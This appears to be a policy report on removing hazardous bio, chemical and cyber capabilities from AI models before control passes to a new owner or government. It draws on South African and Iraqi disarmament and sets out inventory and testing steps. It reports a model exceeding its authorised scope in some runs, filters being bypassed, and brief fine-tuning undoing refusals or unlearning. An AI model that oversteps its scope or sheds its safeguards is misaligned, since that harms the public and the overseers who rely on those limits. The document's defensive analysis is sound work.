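# Removing hazardous AI capabilities before control passes to a new owner or government

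## What changes hands, and what it means to remove a capability

Removing hazardous capabilities before a transfer of control means taking certain abilities out of an AI model while its present owner still controls it. These abilities could contribute to mass harm, chiefly through biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. The holder is the developer or state in control before the transfer, and the successor is the developer, owner or government in control afterwards. A holder may have good reasons to trust itself with a dangerous model, such as having vetted its staff and monitoring its users, but those reasons do not transfer to the successor with the model's files. Researchers have written a good deal about parts of this task but little about the whole, and at least one part, permanently removing knowledge from a trained model, remains unsolved.

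### Weights, training and derivatives

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, and nearly everything it can do is stored in a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, the developer feeds the model text, the model predicts each next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. After trillions of these predictions, the weights encode knowledge of grammar, chemistry, programming and virology, all spread across the same numbers. Much of the difficulty of removing a capability comes from this overlap, because there is no separate set of weights for virology that an engineer could delete.

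Developers call that long first stage pretraining. In post-training, they train the model on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data. It usually costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining costs, and anyone who has the weights can do it. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer, and it is the only stage an ordinary customer uses. The customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on those servers.

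Weights are also easy to copy and to build on. Any model made from another by further training, merging, compression or imitation is a derivative, and the full model behind a reduced version is its parent model. A recent derivative is OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes as a version of GPT-6 Astra with training for authorised vulnerability research. Imitation does not require the weights, because a developer can train a second model on the outputs of the first, which is called distillation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) mentions Anthropic's defences against outsiders who illicitly distil its Claude models. Derivatives complicate a handover because the hazardous capability is probably present in a whole family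 of files, some of them on other people's machines.

### How control passes

A sale is the mildest kind of transfer. A buyer of the whole company gets the weights along with the servers, the filters and the people who maintain them, and the two sides may have months to agree on what the sale includes. A buyer of selected assets may get only the weights.

Removing a capability is harder in an insolvency, because the administrator has to raise money for creditors, the weights may be the most valuable asset left, and the engineers who could do delicate work on them are looking for other jobs. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that states which support AI companies negotiate escrow, meaning a deposit with a third party, for safety documentation or essential model infrastructure in case a major developer fails. Escrow could keep public services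 running after a collapse, but if the deposit included the weights, it would also create another copy to guard.

A state can acquire a model by buying the company that owns it, or by compelling its transfer through a requisition or another legally binding order. A change of government can transfer control without moving the model, because the weights are already on government servers and an election or a coup replaces the people in charge of them. *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a directive in June 2026 to give American soldiers and intelligence officers the most advanced AI systems. The next administration will inherit whatever models those agencies hold.

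Open release of the weights is the most extreme kind of transfer. Anyone can download the file and become a successor, including people the holder would never have sold to, and the holder cannot recall it. A capability removal that is good enough for open release should therefore be good enough for most other transfers. One exception is the sale of a whole company, because the buyer may also get the training data, older versions of the model and the staff who built it.

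### The 2026 argument over public ownership

Proposals for the US government to take over part of an AI developer entered mainstream politics in 2026. Around the start of June, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a plan for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, payable in stock. Buntz names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the targets, while *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a tax that would also cover semiconductor manufacturers. The same week, Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public a stake, and Reuters, citing the news site NOTUS, said that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with companies. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a much smaller version. Leading AI companies would give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly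 wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

Others want full government ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be left to hold. Altman has said, in remarks carried by Futurism, that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence "were a government project", though this did not seem very likely to him on the current trajectory. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such control and describes calls for central management as a familiar response to every big technological change. Cost is another obstacle. HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, a survey of the debate from early December, puts the cost of requisitioning the riskiest developers in the trillions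 of dollars, with Anthropic alone valued at $1.6 trillion. The survey still treats requisition and both stake plans as options under discussion.

The government's actions so far have been more modest. It has taken equity stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Most of the roughly $10 billion it committed relates to a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The companies CBS News gives as examples are in steel, minerals and chips, and none develops AI models. At the start of December, Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia, whose chips are central to AI development. He had said in November that he would have "loved" one but worried about the legal side.

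The government has also used compulsion, which in this case did affect models but not who owned them. In June 2026, according to News.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*, it imposed export controls shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because researchers had found a way around the safety filters. Anthropic suspended access to both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Supervision has also moved forward, again without a change in ownership. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the December milestones for companies that signed a White House accord on AI, including an external auditor for model safety by the end of 2026.

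A state can own a share of an AI company without ever touching its weights. Kalash argues that nationalisation rarely begins with seizure, and that it has already begun if one counts equity stakes, subsidies, procurement dependence and security vetoes. That may be a fair account of politics, but it is too broad for the question of hazardous capabilities. A 5% holding in a passive fund, roughly what Kalash recommends, would bring the state dividends, while half the voting stock could let it decide who gets the files. Golden shares fall in between, giving the state a veto over some company decisions. The US government already has one in U.S. Steel, and Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, notes proposals for similar vetoes over AI companies when public safety is at risk. A state with such a share might block a dangerous sale of weights without ever holding a copy. The size of a stake is therefore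 a rather poor guide to the hazard, and a holder would learn more by asking what rights over the files come with it.

### Four things to do with a model that knows virology

Suppose the model knows virology. It learned the subject from textbooks and papers, it can explain to a student how a vaccine works, and some of the same knowledge could help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much a model can help today. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the company's technical report on an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants on a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have completed it within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. These are the participants' own estimates, and no report from such an exercise has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached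 the second of its thresholds for biological risk.

The smallest step the holder can take is to gate the model, either by filtering out dangerous questions or by admitting only users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Neither measure removes any virology knowledge from the model.

Suppression changes the model's weights. The holder trains the model further until it fails questions about viruses and appears ignorant on tests. But some trace of the knowledge survives, and brief fine-tuning restores it. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, cites evidence that this fine-tuning can restore the knowledge accidentally as well as deliberately. It also warns that many methods intended to erase knowledge only suppress it. These include the usual post-training techniques, which teach a model which answers people prefer but leave the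 underlying ability in place.

The holder has removed a capability such as virology when restoring it takes about as much data and computation as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. If restoring it takes only a hundredth as much, the holder has suppressed the capability, however low the model's test scores. There is no fixed threshold between suppression and removal, and real methods can fall anywhere along the range. The two broad approaches are to keep the hazardous material out of training and to attempt unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge.

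Siddiqui and colleagues are stricter still and count a capability as removed only when nobody can elicit it at all. That is a reasonable aim, but it seems too strict as a test for a handover, because a successor with the weights, enough virology texts and enough computing power can teach the subject to almost any capable model. In its report on protective measures, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says that users can get around a gap in a model's knowledge by supplying the missing material, through fine-tuning or by pasting it into the conversation. The Forum adds that a model may work out filtered knowledge from harmless related facts. A holder can therefore hope to control only how hard it is to get the capability back.

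The holder can also destroy the model by deleting the weights and every copy of them. If no copy or derivative survives, the model's virology capability is gone along with everything else it could do, including work on vaccines, and the successor receives no model. Removing only the hazardous capability loses less, but it still affects legitimate work because the knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher overlaps with the knowledge that helps an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its report that stripping out all such dual-use material would severely degrade a model's usefulness in legitimate science, medicine and security.

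Refusals don't fit neatly into these categories. A model post-trained to decline questions about enhancing viruses still has the knowledge, so refusal is a form of gating. But unlike a filter, refusal behavior comes from the weights and transfers with them. It may not last, though, because a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo this kind of training, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

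### Why a gate stays behind

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, illustrates how a gate works. When a user sends a request to Anthropic's servers, classifiers, which are separate programs trained to recognise risky material, look for high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and for most kinds of biology research. If they find either, the user does not receive Fable's answer. According to Help Net Security, a less capable model replies instead: Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology.

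All of those safeguards are outside the model itself. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic described the containment layer of the earlier Fable 5 as a configuration overlay applied at inference time and distinct from the weights. A successor with a copy of the weights could run the model on its own computers without the classifiers, and would not have to break or bypass anything to do so. User vetting would disappear even more completely, since it consists of application forms, a list of approved customers and the staff who check them.

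A contract can require the buyer to keep the filters running. That might well work in a friendly sale of a whole company, because the same engineers would go on maintaining the same servers. But the protection then depends on the buyer's promise. A hostile government, or a creditor who resells the weights, need not honour it, and those are the successors a holder has most reason to worry about.

In the June episode, researchers found a way past the filters, and Anthropic could respond by cutting off access for every user at once because every request ran through servers it controlled. If a successor had been running its own copy of the weights, that copy would have kept working.

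### How far the leading developers rely on gates

According to the Frontier Model Forum's report, developers currently rely more on measures applied after deployment than on unlearning and similar methods, because they can implement and assess those measures more reliably. It also describes unlearning as possibly reversible with modest effort. Relying on post-deployment measures is sensible for a company that plans to keep its weights, because they are quick to adjust and let a trusted laboratory use a capability that is withheld from the public.

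Anthropic's releases through 2026 follow this pattern. In its June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic conceded that without safeguards, Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity could be misused to cause serious damage. It described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "two configurations" of one model. Anthropic kept the arrangement in November, with Mythos open to organisations that pass a verification programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

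The safeguards themselves have changed over that time. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1 in early testing, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. The company can make such changes without altering the model. It can also disable the safeguards to measure what the model can do without them. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5.5 in a test on 1,829 published software flaws, and the model rediscovered 81.3% of them. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. The figures are Anthropic's own, but a company has little apparent reason to overstate how much its filters hold back.

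OpenAI has done something similar with a different product line. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, and limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to selected customers of its Daybreak Red access tier. International Business Times Australia reports that, by default, requests to the model through OpenAI's API must come from approved networks.

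GPT-6 Cyber has one protection in its weights. OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope a researcher sets, and without safety instructions it went outside that scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. A new owner or government would receive that disposition along with the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. Because it would also have the weights, it could try to train the restraint away.

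## What happened when South Africa and Iraq dismantled weapons programmes

No developer is known to have removed a hazardous capability from an AI model because it was about to lose control of the model. The nearest precedents are weapons programmes. In the early 1990s, South Africa's last white government gave up its nuclear weapons, and a chemical and biological programme, shortly before the country's first fully democratic election. Iraq secretly destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991 after losing a war. No outsider watched any of this. Inspectors could check the government's account fairly quickly only in the South African nuclear case, where enough material and paperwork survived.

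### South Africa's six nuclear weapons

South Africa decided to develop nuclear weapons in 1974. *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993) describes them as a limited deterrent, a response to Soviet expansion in southern Africa and later to the build-up of Cuban forces in Angola. The government planned seven devices and completed six. They had a simple gun-type design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to start a chain reaction. Each device contained 55 kilograms of this uranium, according to *Arsenal and Missile Types*, a profile by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats.

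South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons between July 1990 and September 1991, though accounts disagree about the date. Some give 1989 and others 1991, while the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* says early 1990. The best authority is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose team worked from official documents, programme records and interviews. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the government decided to stop production in November 1989, and de Klerk ordered the dismantling in writing on 26 February 1990. He approved the detailed programme that July. The state arms company, Armscor, returned the uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation between 14 March and 6 September 1991. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee in charge, also dates the start of work on the first device to July 1990.

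South Africa first closed the plant that made its weapons-grade uranium, on 1 February 1990, which stopped the supply of new material. Armscor then removed the uranium from the weapons and melted it down. Workers cut up and melted sensitive mechanical and electrical parts, and detonated the pyrotechnic ones. De Klerk appointed W. L. Mouton, a professor of nuclear physics, as independent auditor to check that every gram of nuclear material was accounted for.

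On 10 July 1991, South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. It signed an agreement opening its nuclear material to inspection on 16 September, ten days after the last uranium was returned. Inspectors arrived in November. The government told them about the uranium but not about the bombs, since the treaty did not require it to declare a programme that had ended.

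The government would have preferred never to admit to the bombs, according to South African History Online. *South Africa comes clean*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that de Klerk disclosed them after US officials and the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that would soon govern the country, charged that South Africa might be hiding bomb components. On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents. The work finished on 23 March, and he told parliament about the weapons the next day. He also invited the inspectors to examine the former programme, though most of its papers had been destroyed.

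### What the inspectors could still check

The strongest evidence was the uranium records. Armscor's were detailed enough for the inspectors to match them with the Atomic Energy Corporation's accounts, and the inspectors concluded that all the weapons-grade uranium supplied for the bombs had been returned.

South Africa could still have made more than it declared. To check, the inspectors compared the uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, going into and out of the plant. Enrichment only sorts uranium, so the amount that enters must equal the amount in the enriched product and the depleted leftovers, plus any losses. This was hard to calculate. Stumpf says that more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium held far more uranium-235 than the weapons-grade product did, and that nobody had analysed their contents accurately enough for the calculation. The inspectors went through thousands of operating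 records, and it took 21 months to reach a favourable verdict. Even then, the IAEA said only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts matched what the plant could have produced.

Gary Milhollin, an American weapons expert quoted in Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons*, estimated that South Africa's six bombs would have needed 150 kilograms of enriched uranium, leaving another 250 kilograms unexplained. But at NTI's figure of 55 kilograms per device, six bombs and a core for the seventh would account for about 385 of the combined 400 kilograms. Most of the gap may have arisen because Milhollin assumed too little uranium in each bomb.

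There was less evidence about the weapons themselves. For the deliverable devices, the inspectors had brief handwritten lists of dismantled parts. They compared these with surviving logbooks and with the identification numbers on leftover components, and the numbers matched. South Africa had kept no such lists for its demonstration device or its experimental ones. Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, told PNNL, an American government laboratory, in an interview that the early dismantling was one of their big problems because the bombs had already been melted into ingots.

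Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, makes the same complaint more strongly. He was the only vetted weapons engineer on the agency's staff, and his first lesson for future inspectors is to prevent the destruction of evidence before anyone has analysed it thoroughly. That is good advice, but drawings and components that prove a bomb existed can also help somebody build one. The inspectors themselves recommended destroying the sensitive items that remained, and they asked South Africa to keep the archive records for only three more months. Kelley says that in the late 1990s the agency then lost its own files on the day-to-day work, and that some were shredded after they turned up in 2008.

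The inspectors also had to decide what counted as destruction. They counted a component as destroyed if nobody could measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, if its function was unrecognisable, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than building a new one. They applied a similar standard to two test shafts in the Kalahari desert, which South Africa filled with sand and concrete in July 1993, this time with inspectors watching. The cost criterion closely resembles the test that separates removal from suppression in an AI model.

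By that standard, South Africa destroyed its bombs but not its ability to build more. It kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under inspection and has used it to produce medical isotopes. This is closer to gating than to removal, because the uranium could still go into a weapon and the protection depends on continued inspections. De Klerk exaggerated when he told reporters that the country would "never be able to build a nuclear device again", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. The uranium was still there, as were the people who had built the first six bombs, and Stumpf puts the cost of the whole programme at only about $200 million. The government dealt with the people mainly through an act of August 1993, which made it a crime for South Africans to help develop weapons of mass destruction.

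Complete confidence in South Africa's disarmament took much longer than the dismantling. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries where the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material. South Africa's government was cooperative and had only six simple bombs, and Kelley expects larger programmes to need decades as well.

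### Did de Klerk want to keep the bomb from the ANC?

De Klerk said he gave up the weapons because they had lost their purpose. With a ceasefire in Angola, Cuban troops leaving and the Cold War over, he saw a nuclear deterrent as an obstacle to better foreign relations. Stumpf largely agrees, and adds that joining the treaty would have brought South Africa little benefit while its racial policies remained, but that this changed once political reform was under way.

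Babbage, in *White Elephants*, finds it more plausible that the government destroyed the arsenal to "tie the hands" of a future ANC government, which it feared might use the weapons or pass on the technology. Other scholars consider a wider range of causes. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, draws on dozens of interviews to examine security, the politics of the organisations involved and international pressure. Van Wyk and Möser (2019) attribute the decision to domestic and regional causes, with some influence from the upheaval in Eastern Europe.

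The direct evidence for Babbage's explanation is weak. Some American and British officials thought the prospect of the ANC inheriting the weapons was a real consideration, according to South African History Online, but the surviving records do not confirm it and most participants have denied it. The denials may be weak evidence, as few officials would want to admit to such a motive after Mandela's election. The timing is also inconclusive, because De Klerk approved the plan in principle before he legalised the ANC in February 1990 but was already preparing to negotiate.

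The ANC had no say in the dismantling and learned of it afterwards. It welcomed South Africa's compliance with the treaty but worried that the government did not have to reveal what it had done before signing. The worry was reasonable, because the old security forces would probably have held any hidden components. A successor may therefore want proof of removal as much as any foreign government does, even when the capability was removed to keep it from that successor.

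### Project Coast

South Africa handled its chemical and biological programme much less carefully. The military ran the programme, called Project Coast, from 1981, largely through front companies and under an army doctor, Wouter Basson. Its scientists worked on tear gas, incapacitating drugs, poisons and pathogens such as anthrax, and some of the poisons were meant for assassinations. South Africa ended the chemical work before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995. No international body verified the end of the chemical or biological work as the IAEA did for the nuclear programme.

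South Africa's military said it dumped its stocks of incapacitants and street drugs at sea in early 1993. No foreign inspector was present, and nobody could measure afterwards what had gone into the water. Project Coast, the country's chemical and biological weapons programme, had made Ecstasy in bulk, so when police arrested its former head, Wouter Basson, in 1997 on suspicion of dealing in Ecstasy, people asked whether the military had dumped all of it. A court acquitted him of every charge in 2002.

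The technical records were a bigger problem. Officials copied them onto optical discs and locked the discs in a safe, and the original papers were supposed to be destroyed. But the government lost track of other copies, and after Basson's arrest, investigators found trunks full of Project Coast documents at the home of one of his associates.

The South African government had also lost track of some of the expertise. Basson left the military in 1993 and made several trips to Libya, which alarmed the American and British governments. In April 1994, about two weeks before the election, they protested formally to de Klerk, seeking a fuller account of the programme and assurances that knowledge from it would not spread. They raised the matter again with Mandela's government, which rehired Basson as a military doctor in 1995, partly to keep watch on him. The arrangement was awkward, but the government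 had few better options because it could not erase what he knew.

### Iraq's secret destruction in 1991

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear material, and to give them up under international supervision. Kelley describes the inspections as among the most intrusive ever forced on a defeated state. Iraq declared part of what it had, then secretly destroyed much of the rest in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present and few usable records.

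Iraq told the inspectors about the destroyed missiles and chemical weapons in March 1992. It did not admit making biological weapons until 1995, when it claimed to have destroyed those in 1991 too. The claim was largely true, but by then Iraq had lied so often that the inspectors could not trust its word.

The inspectors tried to reconstruct events from the remains. Missiles were easier to trace because they are large, metal and marked with serial numbers, and because the Soviet Union had sold Iraq a known number. By digging up fragments and checking records, the inspectors eventually accounted for all but two of 819 imported Scud missiles. Anthrax was much harder. Soil samples could show that Iraq had poured some of it away at a site, but not how many litres. The inspectors also had no reliable figure for how much Iraq had made, so they could not work out how much might be left.

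Supervised destruction also created problems. Kelley recalls that the nuclear inspectors once questioned Iraqi officials about a building the inspectors had blown up, and the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was if they had destroyed it. After destroying an item, the inspectors stopped tracking the remnants, which then disappeared. Witnessing an object's destruction is not enough if nobody has first identified the object.

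The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, citing Iraq's supposed weapons. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. According to Kelley, it also confirmed virtually everything the inspectors had reported about Iraq's nuclear programme. The unwitnessed destruction had left gaps that the inspectors could not close, which made the case for war easier to argue. Better records from 1991 still might not have prevented the war. Kelley says that Iraq was cooperating fully by 2002 and that the United States was clearly determined to invade anyway.

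### Where the comparison with AI fails

The South African verification succeeded because nobody can copy uranium. It is scarce and expensive to enrich, and a kilogram diverted to a hidden bomb would be missing from the accounts. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original unchanged, so comparing inputs and outputs would not reveal an extra copy. A developer could delete a model in front of inspectors and still have a copy on another drive.

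Deleting a model also leaves no physical evidence like Iraq's missile fragments. Server logs may record that someone erased a file, but the holder usually controls the logs, and they don't cover copies on machines that were never connected to the system. This makes it much harder to prove that no copy of a model remains than to prove that no bomb does.

Model weights are more like technical documents than bombs. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, it had a set of bomb drawings and instructions from Pakistan. A nuclear-weapon state took custody of them, but Kelley says it is "impossible to answer" whether they were the only copies. Project Coast's trunks show how easily other copies can exist. The comparison with documents still understates the difficulty, because someone with stolen bomb drawings needs enriched uranium and a workshop, while someone with stolen weights needs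 only suitable computers to run the model, including any capability removed from the official version. Staff also pose a different kind of risk. Basson could carry useful knowledge to Libya in his head. An engineer can't memorise a model's weights but could leave with a copy of them.

Removing a capability from an AI model should be easier to verify than dismantling a bomb in one respect. Kelley and his colleagues never saw an intact South African bomb and had to infer what had happened from scraps and paperwork. An AI model still exists after its holder removes a capability, so inspectors can test it as often as they like. They can learn even more by comparing it with the parent model. But the parent model still has the hazardous capability, so the best evidence of what the holder removed is also what the holder most needs to destroy. South Africa had the same problem with its bomb drawings,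 and it destroyed most of its papers before the inspectors could read them.

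## Taking stock and deciding what to hand over

Inspectors could account for South Africa's uranium because the state arms company had recorded where it went. A holder that wants to remove a capability from an AI model needs a similar record before it changes anything. It also has more to list, because a successor could rebuild the capability from many things besides the finished model.

Developers' published safety policies offer little help with such a list. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and identifies nine recurring elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. Eleven of the policies include measures to keep unauthorised people away from the weights, but none of the nine elements deals with a change of owner. The policies are more useful for deciding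 which capabilities to worry about. OpenAI's, for example, rates a model High for biological and chemical risk if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

### The inventory

The final weights contain the whole capability, and a successor can use them immediately. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made at intervals during training. A successor who finds a checkpoint from before the removal gets the capability without having to rebuild it. A checkpoint from before post-training is arguably worse, because the model had not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, warn that theft and insiders are a particular danger for organisations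 that handle several versions of a model or keep unprotected weights for research.

Removing a capability from the parent model doesn't remove it from derivatives the holder has already made, such as a version fine-tuned for a large customer. Fine-tuning adapters, which are small files of adjustments applied on top of a model's weights, are easier to overlook. If the holder once made an adapter for finding software flaws, a successor could load it onto the reduced model and might recover some of the lost skill, though probably not all of it, because the adapter was fitted to different weights.

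The inventory should include hazardous training data, because it lets a successor teach a model the capability again. The most convenient collection may be the forget set, the texts about a subject that engineers gather to make a model unlearn it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built one forget set from biomedical papers and another from cybersecurity material on the code-sharing site GitHub. When they fine-tuned a small model on cybersecurity text after unlearning, it regained the test score it had lost. The inventory should also include the dangerous questions that a developer collects to train its filters.

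Training environments are simulated settings in which a model practises a task while a program scores each attempt. For hacking, an environment might be a deliberately vulnerable server that the model has to break into. Environments matter more for cyber capabilities than for biology, because a program can check immediately whether a break-in worked but not whether a virus would spread. Even without any texts on hacking, a successor with the environments and enough computing power could train the skill back into the model by trial and error.

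A reduced model can also become more dangerous if the holder's tool software lets it search the web, run code or divide a long job among several copies of itself. Bowen and colleagues count this software as part of the model, because the same weights can do more with better tools.

A successor could use the model's stored outputs, meaning its past answers, for distillation. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained its models on outputs from its rival OpenAI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). The records of the holder's own safety testers deserve particular care because testers try to extract the worst answers the model can give.

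Finally, the staff know which data mattered, which settings worked and which expensive attempts failed. They could make rebuilding the capability much cheaper. The holder can't delete this knowledge, as South Africa found with Basson, so it has to rely on confidentiality agreements and on knowing where the staff go next.

For everything else, the inventory should record where each copy is, who can open it and which model it came from. The finished inventory would be very useful to a thief, so the holder has to guard it too.

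### Measuring the capability with safeguards off

The holder then needs to measure what the model can do before removing any capabilities. It has to take this baseline with the filters off and on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Otherwise, a low score could reflect refusals or filtering rather than a lack of capability.

Bowen and colleagues call such a version a pre-mitigation model. It should answer every request it can and be at least as capable as the public version on ordinary subjects. There may be no such version on file, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same stage. Engineers then have to make a "helpful-only" model for the test, which gives the holder another dangerous set of weights to add to the inventory.

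Companies have been vague about what they tested. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had run cybersecurity tests on Llama 3.1 "without guardrails", yet the models still refused some requests. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without saying how often they refused. Publishing the refusal rate would make this clearer. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, gives the rate for one comparison model. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, too few to affect its scores much.

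Even a model that never refuses may perform below its best, because results also depend on the prompts, tools and patience of the testers. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities. A holder should make the same effort, since a successor with more time may find abilities that the holder missed in a hurried baseline test.

### What WMDP measures

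The best-known public test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 developing. Their paper reports 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, though later papers report fewer. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%.

WMDP leaves out the most dangerous knowledge because publishing it would help attackers. Its questions cover related knowledge instead, such as the steps before the dangerous one or the components of a weapon. For example, questions about published research on making pathogens more transmissible serve as a proxy for the ability to design a new virus. The cybersecurity questions focus on finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, which is often the hardest part of an attack.

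Reviewers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The researchers gave both the public and the withheld questions to two models, before and after unlearning, and each model scored about the same on both sets each time. This is decent evidence that the public biology questions are a proxy for more dangerous knowledge, although both models were small by current standards.

A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. But an attempted removal can also lower the score by teaching the model to refuse or by damaging it so badly that it can't answer anything, so the holder needs to test general ability alongside WMDP.

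Some of the questions are also too easy to guess. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, cites evidence that models can beat chance on multiple-choice tests when they see only the answer options and not the question. It removed the WMDP biology questions that were open to such shortcuts, which left 868 of 1,273. A model that knew no virology could therefore score above the 25% expected by chance on the full set. A fairer target than 25% is the score of a comparable model that was never taught the hazardous material.

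The biology section is also becoming too easy for strong models. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on it in 2024, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 86.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The test can still show a large drop in a model's score after a removal, but it is a poor measure of how far a leading model exceeds these two.

Li and colleagues list other gaps in WMDP. A model may have memorised an answer from a paper without understanding it. The questions also don't test whether a model would give useful help at the right moment while somebody was planning an attack. The researchers warn that relying on WMDP alone after unlearning could create a false sense of safety.

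These gaps matter most in cybersecurity. An attacker must find a way in, exploit it, keep control of the machine and try something else when a step fails. A model with tools can look up facts it lacks and learn from error messages, so it may attack a network far better than you would expect from its quiz score. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs tests in which models attack simulated networks. A holder needs practical tests like these as well as WMDP. Otherwise the holder might remove a model's knowledge of well-known hacking software but leave most of its ability to hack.

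### Testing before and after the removal

Bowen and colleagues want companies to report results from before and after applying safeguards, because either set alone can mislead. If a model has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses to use them, running it on the company's own servers may be acceptable, but Bowen and colleagues advise against giving outsiders full access. If such a model refuses poorly, the company should strengthen the safeguards before deploying it in any form. A model with no dangerous capabilities may be safe to release even if it refuses poorly, though weak refusals are a warning about the next, more capable model. If it also refuses well, the risk is probably minimal.

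Refusals offer very little protection once the weights change hands, so testers should compare the parent model with the reduced model with refusals turned off in both. Suppose the parent scores 80% on the biology questions and the reduced model scores 30%. If the testers left the reduced model's refusals on, the whole drop might come from declined questions, and a successor could reverse it with a little fine-tuning. The testers should also use the same prompts and tools for both models, so that the capability removal is the only difference between them. They need separate tests to find out whether the lower score would survive further training.

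An outside evaluator should ideally witness the baseline tests, because nobody can repeat them once the holder has destroyed the parent model. Access to models without safeguards used to be rare. Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that government agencies and other outside evaluators mainly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them no other version.

### Four choices

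Once the inventory and baseline are complete, the holder can hand over the full model with conditions, a reduced model, access without the weights, or nothing.

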